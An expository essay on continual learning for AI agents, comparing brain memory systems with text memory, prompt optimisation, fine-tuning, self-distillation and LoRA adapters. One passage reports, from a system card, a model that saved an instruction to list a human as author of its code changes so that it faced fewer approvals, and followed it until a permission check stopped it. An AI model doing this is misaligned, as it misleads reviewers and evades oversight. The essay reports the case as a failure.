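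Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, makes the more general objection that a patient can show only what one system does without the other, while a healthy brain may use both. In one experiment, Kalra and colleagues told people a rule for sorting items by shape, while the items' colours also suggested the right category. People answered more slowly when colour and shape indicated different categories, which suggests that knowledge of the rule and of the colours both influenced the same decision.

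The Parkinson's study leaves open whether there are more than two systems. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues tested patients with Huntington's, which also affects the striatum. The patients did very badly on probabilistic prediction but normally on artificial grammar learning, in which people pick up the hidden rules behind strings of letters. Amnesic patients can do both. Skill acquisition, which looks like one component, may itself have several parts that can fail separately.

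### When the cortex learns quickly

The original theory implied that the cortex needs a long time to absorb anything new. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, found an exception. They trained rats to associate six flavours of food with six places in an arena. A rat tasted one flavour in a starting box, then had to dig for more of it in the right place. Learning the six pairs took weeks. The researchers then introduced two new flavours in new places, for one trial each. The rats remembered both new pairs the next day. They kept these memories if the researchers destroyed the hippocampus 48 hours after the trial, but lost them if the surgery took place after only three hours.

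Tse and colleagues concluded that the rats had built a schema, an organized body of knowledge that the new pairs fitted into. In a second arena, with different flavours and a different layout, the rats learned as slowly as they had the first time, so they had not become faster learners in general. Another group trained in two rooms, one where each flavour kept its place and one where the pairings changed every two sessions. Both rooms were familiar, but the rats learned new pairs in one trial only where the old pairings had been consistent. Their fast learning was limited to a domain, much as it would be in machines if the piecemeal view is right.

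Critics suggested that the cortex might have stored the new pairs from the beginning and needed some hours to stabilize them, in which case no memory had moved out of the hippocampus. Tse's group rejected this reading in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), but described the experiments that would settle the question. On either account, the cortex had learned much faster than the theory allowed.

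McClelland went back to the network of plants and animals to find out why. He trained it on either a new bird that flies, which fitted its earlier training, or a new bird that swims and doesn't fly. The network learned about the flying bird quickly and without harm to its other knowledge, but the swimming bird still needed slow, mixed training. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the weights changed more when the new facts fitted. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to describe cortical learning as "prior-knowledge dependent" instead of slow. Interference remains a problem when new facts conflict with existing knowledge.

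They also gave the hippocampus a larger role. The original theory left generalization to the cortex, but the hippocampus takes part when people who learn that A goes with B and B with C soon infer a link between A and C. It also influences what the cortex learns, because its replay favours rewarding events instead of sampling the past evenly. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one. Extra replay would keep the many ordinary encounters from outweighing the rare, important one.

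The division into fast and slow learning is approximate. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and that memory for events works over periods from less than a minute to much longer.

### Separable parts in one design

The patients are good evidence that persistent memory and skill can exist separately in an adult, but much weaker evidence that either could have developed alone. H.M. was 27 when he had his operation, and his cortex had been learning with the help of a hippocampus all his life. That could matter a lot, because Tse's rats kept what they knew if they lost the hippocampus after training, but a group that lost it beforehand had learned none of the six pairs after 13 sessions. Some people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life still acquire a good deal of factual knowledge.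 Tse and colleagues caution that the cortex may not have done this alone in these people, since some hippocampal tissue may still have worked or the developing brain may have reorganized itself.

The brain's systems also don't map one to one onto the four components. No region is responsible for resistance to forgetting. On this theory, that resistance comes from the hippocampus holding new material while the cortex absorbs it, so it depends on persistent memory. Personalization has no obvious region either. The bookkeeper's knowledge of her manager's wishes might be a remembered remark, a habit or part of her general understanding of managers.

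A version of the single-breakthrough view could still be right. Language models lack a path between their context and their weights. If that path is something like replay, one good method of transfer could improve memory, skill and retention together, even if the two stores stayed distinct. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen describes two ways forward. Existing techniques for writing notes, retrieving them and training on them may be enough once developers combine them and the costs fall. Or researchers may have to remove the boundary between context and weights. The second sounds more like a breakthrough, since the first would probably happen gradually. Brains are evidence that an integrated system is possible, but we can't tell from them which route engineers will take.

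Machines also lack some of the limits that shaped the brain. A hippocampal memory fades, so the cortex has to absorb it in time or lose it. A computer can keep an exact record of every experience for as long as it has storage, and developers can retrain a model on the whole collection. The arguments about averaging and overlap still apply to artificial networks because they are mathematical. A machine that keeps exact records avoids the dilemma by having a second store, so it still divides the work in roughly the way McClelland and colleagues described. That store can be an ordinary file, which a developer can add to a finished model without changing how the network learns.

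## Memory kept as text: context, notes and retrieval

Current AI agents keep most of what they learn on the job as text, which the harness saves and later reads back into the context window. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes such an agent by π_θ(a | o, C), the probability that it takes action a given its current observation o and context C. The weights θ never change, so the agent can improve only through C. Because the window is limited, something has to choose what goes into C, and that choice can go wrong in many ways.

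### One correction, from event to deletion

Suppose the accounting firm gives some of its bookkeeping to an agent. The agent emails the builder a reminder about his January invoice, and the manager complains that nobody should chase a customer over a disputed bill.

To do better next month, the agent first has to notice that it has something to learn. If the manager had apologized to the builder without telling the agent, it would have had no sign of a mistake. It then has to write down the right lesson. "Don't email the builder" is too narrow, because other customers dispute invoices too, and "ask before sending any email" would make the agent nearly useless. The note has to stay in storage, where a later summary may drop it. The agent has to find it when the next reminders are due, although a search for "reminder" may miss a note about disputes. Then it has to follow the note. If the firm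 changes its policy, somebody has to correct or delete the note.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released that June, reports failures of this kind from a sample of 886 everyday uses inside the company. In one case, the model built a screenshot tool that risked taking over a user's browser during a video meeting. Its project memory already described a safer method that worked on that machine, but the model had not checked it. In another, the model had earlier saved an instruction to list a human as the author of its code changes, because changes by an agent needed two approvals instead of one. It followed this bad instruction until a permission check stopped it. Anthropic also has a label for cases in which the model made the same mistake again even though the right correction was in a memory file or the user had repeated it.

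Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports fewer reckless actions, but the model still ignored key instructions and sometimes kept trying actions that weren't working. In those cases the evidence may already be in the context window, in which case better storage would not help.

Deciding what to delete is hard because, as Run and Ding point out, old evidence can become misleading when circumstances change and useful again when they change back. If the bakery switches to monthly payments for a year and then returns to quarterly ones, an agent that deleted the old note has to relearn the quarterly schedule, and one that kept both notes without dates cannot tell which applies. Run and Ding therefore want tests to measure how quickly an agent recovers after a change, since average performance can hide slow recovery.

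### From full history to stored skills

The simplest form of memory is the full history, kept in the context window. It keeps details whose importance nobody has recognized yet, but models use information less reliably when the window is very full. Anthropic measured this with GraphWalks, a test that fills the window with a network of linked nodes. The model must then find, for example, the nodes a certain number of steps from a starting point. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 fell further, from 85.9 to 68.1.

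Compaction replaces the history with a summary so that work can continue. Anthropic used it when testing Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The model had a context window of 1 million tokens and could use up to 10 million in total. The harness summarized the history when it reached 200,000 tokens, and the model scored 88%. Search can still work after compaction because the agent mostly needs to remember what it has found and ruled out.

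Repeated summarizing is riskier. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. They used AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. They call this context collapse.

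A retrieval system keeps records outside the context window and loads only those that seem relevant. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, an agent that plays the card game without its own chat log in context. For every decision, the software assembles a fresh context from a fixed catalogue of information. This keeps the context small through hundreds of decisions, but the agent depends on the catalogue having a place for the information it turns out to need.

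Unlike retrieved records, a notebook contains conclusions that the model wrote itself. The agent's note about disputed invoices is a notebook entry, while the manager's original email is a record.

Agents can also store skills, as instructions or as code. A script that matches bank payments to invoices works the same way every time and takes up almost no room in the context window, but it breaks if the bank changes its file format. Written instructions are more flexible, though they can stop being useful over time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes guidance for Fable 5 that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and should be removed if the new model does better without them.

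### ACE: editing a playbook one item at a time

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, ACE, to prevent context collapse. Its memory is a playbook of separate items, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every item has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. The method repeats four steps.

1. A model in the role of Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which items were useful or misleading.
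2. The same model, as Reflector, reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
3. As Curator, it turns these lessons into a few new or changed items.
4. An ordinary program merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

The model never rewrites the whole playbook, so one bad summary cannot erase it. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, from 42.4% to 59.4%. A version with no Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks still reached 55.1%, which suggests that most of the gain came from accumulating separate items.

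Those figures are for a Reflector that could see the correct answers. Without them the score was still 57.2%, because the Reflector could see whether the code ran or crashed. FiNER, a financial test that involves choosing among 139 labels for terms in company filings, offers no such signal. When ACE updated its playbook after each FiNER question, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers and fell to 67.3% without them. The model had filled its memory with lessons from answers it could not check. Many office jobs look more like FiNER than AppWorld, since mistakes such as a badly judged email rarely produce an error message.

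### GEPA: testing each change before keeping it

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats prompt writing as a search. Its algorithm needs practice tasks and a way to score the results. It sets some tasks aside for comparing prompts and uses the rest for feedback. The search begins with a pool containing one simple prompt. At each step, the algorithm picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and collects the scores and any comments, such as compiler errors. A language model uses these to propose a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same batch, the algorithm adds it to the pool and scores it on the comparison tasks. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns the prompt with the best average score on those tasks.

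GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one comparison task. It discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. If one bookkeeping prompt does best overall but mishandles refunds, GEPA can still build on a weaker prompt that is the only one to get refunds right. A search that always revised the best overall prompt would never do so. On four benchmarks, GEPA's selection rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, against 6.1 for always revising the best overall prompt.

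One system answers questions by searching twice, and its original instruction for the second search was just to write a query. GEPA rewrote the instruction to include the fact that the first search often covers only one part of the question. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the user wanted that of the whole region, the next query should name the region. With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised the score on these questions from 42.3% to 62.3%. It also raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.9%. That average was higher than the one achieved by a reinforcement learning method that changed the weights, but GEPA did not beat that method on competition mathematics.

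Agrawal and colleagues found that better optimization methods tended to produce shorter prompts, while Zhang and colleagues argue that short prompts lose the details agents need. Differences between tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues accept that brief instructions often suit HotpotQA, the benchmark used in the two-search example, and ACE does best when an agent has to know many specific facts about its tools.

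### The case that text is enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* argues that text can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, and detailed documentation that it can open when needed. A more capable model would replace it every few months, and would inherit and tidy its notes.

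The essay uses made-up but conservative numbers to estimate how long the space for memories would last. If half of a 1-million-token window is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. By then, a new model might compress the notes or have a larger window. If memories took up only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

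According to the essay, present memory systems disappoint because writing good notes is hard. The model has to identify what it learned during the current job, since a fresh copy already knows the rest, and predict how that copy will interpret a few terse lines. The essay proposes training this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on all the copies' results, with a penalty for long notes. The scheme was untested when the essay was written, but it needs only familiar training methods.

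If the essay is right, stronger models should benefit more from the same memory facility. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that access to persistent files improved the model's play at Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The announcement gives no scores, so both gains could have been small. Neither the June nor the September system card lists a similar memory experiment among its capability tests.

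Other evidence is mixed. Tessl, which sells tools for programming agents and so has an interest in the result, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ready-made skill files. Fable 5 gained 17.2 points and Opus 4.8 gained 17.5. The models in Anthropic's game presumably wrote their own notes, so the stronger model's advantage may lie in deciding what to write. But prompts that GEPA developed using the weaker Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA discards revisions that fail a test, which may make up for a weaker writer's poor judgement, whereas an agent in an office usually has to use its first draft without such a test.

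### A fact and a skill

Text is close to ideal for a fact such as "the bakery pays its flour supplier quarterly". The agent can store it exactly after hearing it once, the manager can read it, and anyone can delete it. Half a million tokens would hold tens of thousands of such sentences. The remaining problems are finding the right sentence and knowing whether it is still true, and solving them doesn't require changing the weights.

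The manager's eye for suspicious entries is a much harder case. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* made the same objection using chess: language models can learn the rules from their context, but they cannot match the best human players by studying a similar number of games in context. The author replied that a model could record its mistakes and the reasons for them, and that a fresh copy with those notes would play better. These claims can both be true, since notes may help a weak player a lot and still leave it far behind an expert, who recognizes thousands of positions without consulting a rule for each.

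The agent could keep examples instead of an explanation. It might store 200 old entries with the manager's verdicts and pick up the pattern through in-context learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, filling the context window with examples added 3.6 points on AppWorld and 0.5 on the financial tests, compared with 17.0 and 12.8 for ACE's written lessons. However, a model could put the lessons from those tasks into words, so examples may be relatively more useful when the lessons are hard to describe.

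An agent could also get around this limit by writing and saving code. With a chess program it had written, for example, it could play far better than it could by its own judgement. That works because chess has exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody knows how to write a comparable program for the manager's instincts about a set of accounts.

### What text supplies

Text memory therefore provides most of persistent memory and the part of personalization that people can state or demonstrate. Its effect on skills is uneven. In Tessl's test, the skill files improved instruction-following by more than 27 points but task completion by fewer than 5. The models could usually do the work already, and the files mainly helped them do it in the required way.

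Fixed weights protect old abilities from catastrophic forgetting, but text in the context can still stop a model from using them. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA in reverse to find instructions that make a model fail. Adding irrelevant trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a mathematics prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began printing a placeholder instead of its answer. Unlike damage to weights, this failure can be reversed by removing the text.

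A stronger model may improve several of these components together, because the judgement that picks out a useful fact also helps it record a preference or explain a procedure. That would count against the idea that every component needs its own advance. It would not favour a single breakthrough either, since general ability has been rising with each release and the notes would improve along with it. There is still little evidence that the notes improve in this way. Even if they do, skills that are hard to describe would lag behind facts and preferences, as the piecemeal view predicts. The commenter who raised chess thought that a model's internal record of its context could in principle hold such skills, but that no current method puts them there.

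## Writing experience into the weights of a language model

A bookkeeping agent needs to learn some things that are hard to put into notes, such as how to spot suspicious entries as the manager does. The alternative is to train the model on its experience. The firm, or whoever runs the model for it, turns records of the past month's work into training examples and fine-tunes a copy of the model, which means resuming its training on those examples. If the copy passes its tests, it replaces the old model.

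The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, which someone has to supply, and the model learns to predict the answer token by token, as in pretraining. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which continued fine-tuning eroded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The larger models in the study lost more.

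### Repeating a fact without using it

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The bakery pays its flour supplier quarterly." The training makes the model more likely to predict "quarterly" after those words. It may do little to help the model answer "Which large payments are due in March?", which depends on the same fact but shares hardly any of the wording. A model with the sentence in its context window would usually use that fact in its answer.

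In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on new articles with putting the right article in its context. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after the training cutoff of their model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Some questions were direct, such as which regions the 2025 Myanmar earthquake affected, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. After training on the articles, the model gave fully correct answers to 9% of the direct questions and got 7% of the indirect ones right. Without this training but with the right article in its context, it scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones.

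Training on questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote from the articles raised both scores to 80%. This training set was about five times as long as the articles, so some of the improvement may come from repeating each fact more often and in different words.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write such material for itself. Their system, SEAL, repeats four steps.

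1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. A program fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers, out of five for each passage, and trains the model to write more like it.

After two rounds of reward training with 50 passages each, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 47.0% of questions about new passages when it was trained on implications it had written from them. It scored 32.7% with no update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, 39.7% with implications it wrote before the reward training, and 46.3% with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The wording of the instruction mattered as much as the reward training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model,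 before reward training, to rewrite each passage in several ways, it scored 49.4%, and reward training raised that to 55.6%.

SEAL does nothing specific to prevent forgetting. When the model edited itself after each passage in a stream, its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse. The reward training also needs a lot of computation, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of this training took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

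SEAL's learning signal comes from questions with known answers, which accompany every training passage. Ordinary text, such as a firm's emails, has no such questions. Once the model has learned to write good self-edits, it can write them for this text too, but nothing checks whether a particular edit worked. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions about a passage while it is still in context.

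### Storing facts in a few memory slots

Better training text helps a model use a new fact but does not protect old ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to protect them by limiting which weights change. One layer of their 1.3-billion-parameter model looks up information in a table of a million slots, using only 32 slots per lookup.

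Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that this material uses heavily and other text seldom uses. It scores each slot by

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text kept for comparison, 1,000 in the main experiments, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the new lookups but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.01 × log 1 = 0. If it appears in only nine of them, it scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. The program updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

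Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. When they updated just 500 slots at a time, the model learned at least as much as it did with other methods, and its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. The model forgot more when they chose slots only by how often the new fact used them, without the comparison to ordinary text.

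These models were built with memory layers, which most language models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the layers to pretrained models and again reports that the models learn facts quickly and forget little.

Sparse memory finetuning has the least demanding training signal of all these methods because the model only has to predict the next token of a text. The text must therefore contain what the model is meant to learn. Lin and colleagues tested only facts, and they acknowledge that retrieval already works well for those. They name programming as a next step, but a skill may not fit into a few hundred memory slots as easily as a fact such as the length of a swimmer's ban.

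### Practising a skill

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on an expert's error-free record of a many-step task such as a month-end close. But if the model miscopies a total halfway through its own attempt, it is in a situation the record never covered, and one error tends to lead to others. Training the model on its own attempts (on-policy learning) instead of an expert's records (off-policy learning) avoids this problem.

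Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts a task several times and a checker scores each attempt. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failures less likely. If all four attempts fail, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

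*RL's Razor* compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, using software tools and a simulated robot picking up a can. The models trained with GRPO kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged as they improved at the new task, while the models fine-tuned on example answers lost more of their earlier abilities the better they did at it.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. Suppose the agent has to categorize a flour invoice, and the firm accepts either "ingredients" or "raw materials". At first the model gives "ingredients" a probability of 0.4, "raw materials" 0.1 and the wrong answer "office supplies" 0.5. The distance from the old probabilities p to the new ones q is the KL divergence,

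KL(q, p) = Σ q log(q / p)

Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. In the idealized case, it removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in proportion, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The distance is then log 2, or 0.69. If the example answers all happen to say "raw materials", supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, and the distance approaches log 10, or 2.30. Both models are now always right, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning has moved more than three times as far.

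*RL's Razor* tests this explanation with a small network that sorts images of digits into odd and even, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image. The distance predicted almost all of the variation in how much the network forgot about another task, recognizing clothes. The best predictor used the same formula with p and q exchanged. The researchers then worked out which set of correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So choosing a nearby solution protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to find one. The distance was a weaker but still good predictor in language models.

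Later studies differ on how far this protection extends. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning barely affected several models' ability to follow instructions. But in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting when they trained vision-language models on a more varied series of reasoning tasks. They point out that developers usually measure and limit drift on the current task, while forgetting comes from drift on earlier ones. Limiting the first may also limit the second when a model learns one new task, but not over a long series.

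Reinforcement learning also needs a way to check the model's work. The firm can check the month-end close, because the books have to agree with the bank statement, but it has no such check for emails. Even when the work can be checked, a single score for a long job does not show which step went wrong.

### Learning from a demonstration or a complaint

Self-distillation gets a more detailed signal from the model's ability to learn in context. Shenfeld and colleagues' version, called SDFT, uses two copies of a model. The student sees only the request and writes an answer. The teacher also has a demonstration of a good answer in its context. It reads what the student wrote and, at each point, computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

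loss = Σₜ KL(student's probabilities for token t, teacher's probabilities for token t)

The student model trains on its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but the attempts don't need to be scored. The teacher's weights slowly move toward the student's, so both models improve.

This works only if the demonstration makes the teacher better. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with a suitable demonstration. The teacher was also about half as far from the original model as a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so it is the kind of nearby target that *RL's Razor* recommends. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn, SDFT kept each skill while adding the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved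 to another.

SDFT also worked for facts. On the disaster articles, the model scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, nearly as high as with the article in context. But the teacher saw both the article and the answer to each training question. When it saw only the article, the model's score on direct questions was 75%. The method therefore still relied on GPT-5 to write questions and answers.

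SDFT took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose in-context learning was too weak. It did four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Students sometimes copied the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. SDFT also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason at length before answering.

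A complaint can take the place of the demonstration. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put feedback on the student's attempt into the teacher's context. Their method, SDPO, gives each possible next token its own advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the model originally gave the first word of the payment reminder in the agent's email to the builder a probability of 0.6. With the manager's complaint about chasing disputed bills in its context, the model gives that word a probability of 0.06. The word's advantage is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, while words unrelated to the mistake get advantages near zero. GRPO would penalize every word in the email equally, including the polite greeting.

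Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests as feedback on programming problems. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Neither method caused much forgetting. The model's average on four tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. SDPO did better when feedback included both the program's output and a correct solution the model had found in another attempt. Like SDFT, it helped larger models more, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

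The model was scored on the same 131 programming problems it trained on, and the researchers held back only half of the tests used to check its programs. The result therefore shows efficient learning from feedback on particular problems, but not a more general improvement in programming. The science and tool-use experiments used separate questions for the final test. In those experiments, SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin in chemistry but scored slightly lower in biology.

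### Doubts about what the student learns

By October 2026, other researchers had tested self-distillation more widely, with less encouraging results. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined SDPO and a closely related method on programming, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The researchers attribute most of the gains to overfitting, or to the student picking up ways of reasoning that the model already had.

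Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, studied models that can either write out their reasoning or answer directly. The largest gains in mathematics came when a teacher that reasoned at length trained a student that answered directly. Teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as or better than those that also saw a worked solution. The student had learned to use some of the model's existing ability without the long reasoning, and the solution contributed little.

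Extra information can even do harm. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes experiments in which extra information reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% of their original score, but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions. According to the review, information is riskier the more of the solution it gives away, because the student may memorize the result. In earlier work, however, Shenfeld and colleagues raised a reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% using examples that contained no worked reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

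Researchers have also tried to control how much the teacher changes the student. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, set a target between the two:

target ∝ student^(1−λ) × teacher^λ

With λ = 1 this is ordinary SDFT, and with λ = 0 nothing changes. If there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.8, λ = ½ produces a target of 0.5. The method sets λ separately for each token so that the target contains a fixed amount of the teacher's information. It also constrains the student to stay close to the original model, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The method outperformed SDFT in seven of eight model-task combinations and matched it in the other. On tests of earlier abilities, 73% of its scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

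Staying close to the original model can limit what the student learns. If the student fails every attempt, the teacher can only comment on bad answers. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that in such cases models gained very little from on-policy training but still learned a good deal from off-policy training. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) describes grafting, a method for learning from answers that the current model did not write. Grafting beat self-distillation on hard problems and new facts, and retained old abilities better. This fits the earlier finding in *RL's Razor* that well-chosen examples can cause less forgetting than practice.

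### One recipe with different signals

Many of these methods put some experience, such as a demonstration, an error message or an article, in the model's context, and then train the model to behave the same way without it. SEAL differs in its details, but it also has the model read a passage and write training data based on it. The same procedure can be used with different kinds of content, though the side effects vary. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) used one training procedure with demonstrations, feedback and rephrasings, and found that how far the model drifted from its original behaviour depended much more on the kind of content than on who had written it.

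Self-distillation supports the single-breakthrough view better than text memory does, because it provides the missing way to transfer both facts and skills from context into weights. SDFT and SDPO both work better in models that learn better in context, which suggests a shared cause. But the benefit grew steadily with model size in these experiments, so that cause looks more like general ability than a separate discovery. Researchers still disagree about whether the student model should train on its own answers, and the gains in reasoning are in doubt.

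The learning signal is further from a general solution. Models needed paraphrases or questions with answers to learn facts, and a checker, a demonstration or informative feedback to learn skills. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to automate part of this by training a component that chooses and condenses past experience for the teacher, but it still checks that the teacher predicts better than the student. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning, which produces new attempts, with self-distillation, which consolidates the useful ones.

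An accounting firm produces most of these signals somewhere. The books can be checked against bank statements, the manager's corrected entries are demonstrations, and his complaints are feedback. The system would still have to find these signals, connect a complaint with a decision made weeks earlier, and work out whether it reflects a lasting rule or a passing irritation. Hübotter and colleagues warn that SDPO may learn nothing from misleading feedback, and leave open whether it works on tasks where the answer can't be verified. Much of the agent's correspondence with the builder consists of such tasks.

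## Small add-on parts for one user or one body of text

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one user or one body of text, while the shared model stays unchanged. A firm that uses one doesn't have to store and run its own fine-tuned copy of the whole model, or pay someone to do it. Notes can record the preferences a user states, but an adapter can also pick up habits that nobody has put into words. Adapters therefore help show whether a system can have personalization without the other components.

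### A small correction to a large matrix

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-8 adapter, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many.

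A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns those numbers into an adjustment to the output. With a rank of 1, A would produce a single number measuring how closely the input matched one pattern, and the adapter would add a fixed adjustment scaled by that number. The rank therefore limits how many independent changes an adapter can make to a layer. But Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

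Adapters take up much less storage than full copies of a model. GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, and a rank-4 adapter for some of its matrices takes up about 35 MB. Storing a hundred customized versions takes 354 GB with adapters and 35 TB as full copies.

Adapters are harder to run when one server has many customers. A server with one customer can add the adapter BA to the model's weights W in advance and run as fast as it would without the adapter. It can switch customers by subtracting one adapter and adding another. But a merged matrix is right for only one customer, so the server cannot process different customers' requests in one batch. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps W and BA separate, computing Wx for the whole batch at once and BAx separately for each adapter. It stores the adapters in main memory and copies them to the graphics chip when requests need them, so one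 chip can serve thousands of adapters with little overhead.

The overhead grows when many customers are active at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured a batch of 256 requests to a 3-billion-parameter model. Each step took 22 milliseconds with 8 different adapters and 49 milliseconds with 128. Some of the extra time was waste in the serving software, which they reduced. Separate weights for each user reduce the savings from a shared model but don't eliminate them, contrary to what *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* supposed.

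### One adapter per user

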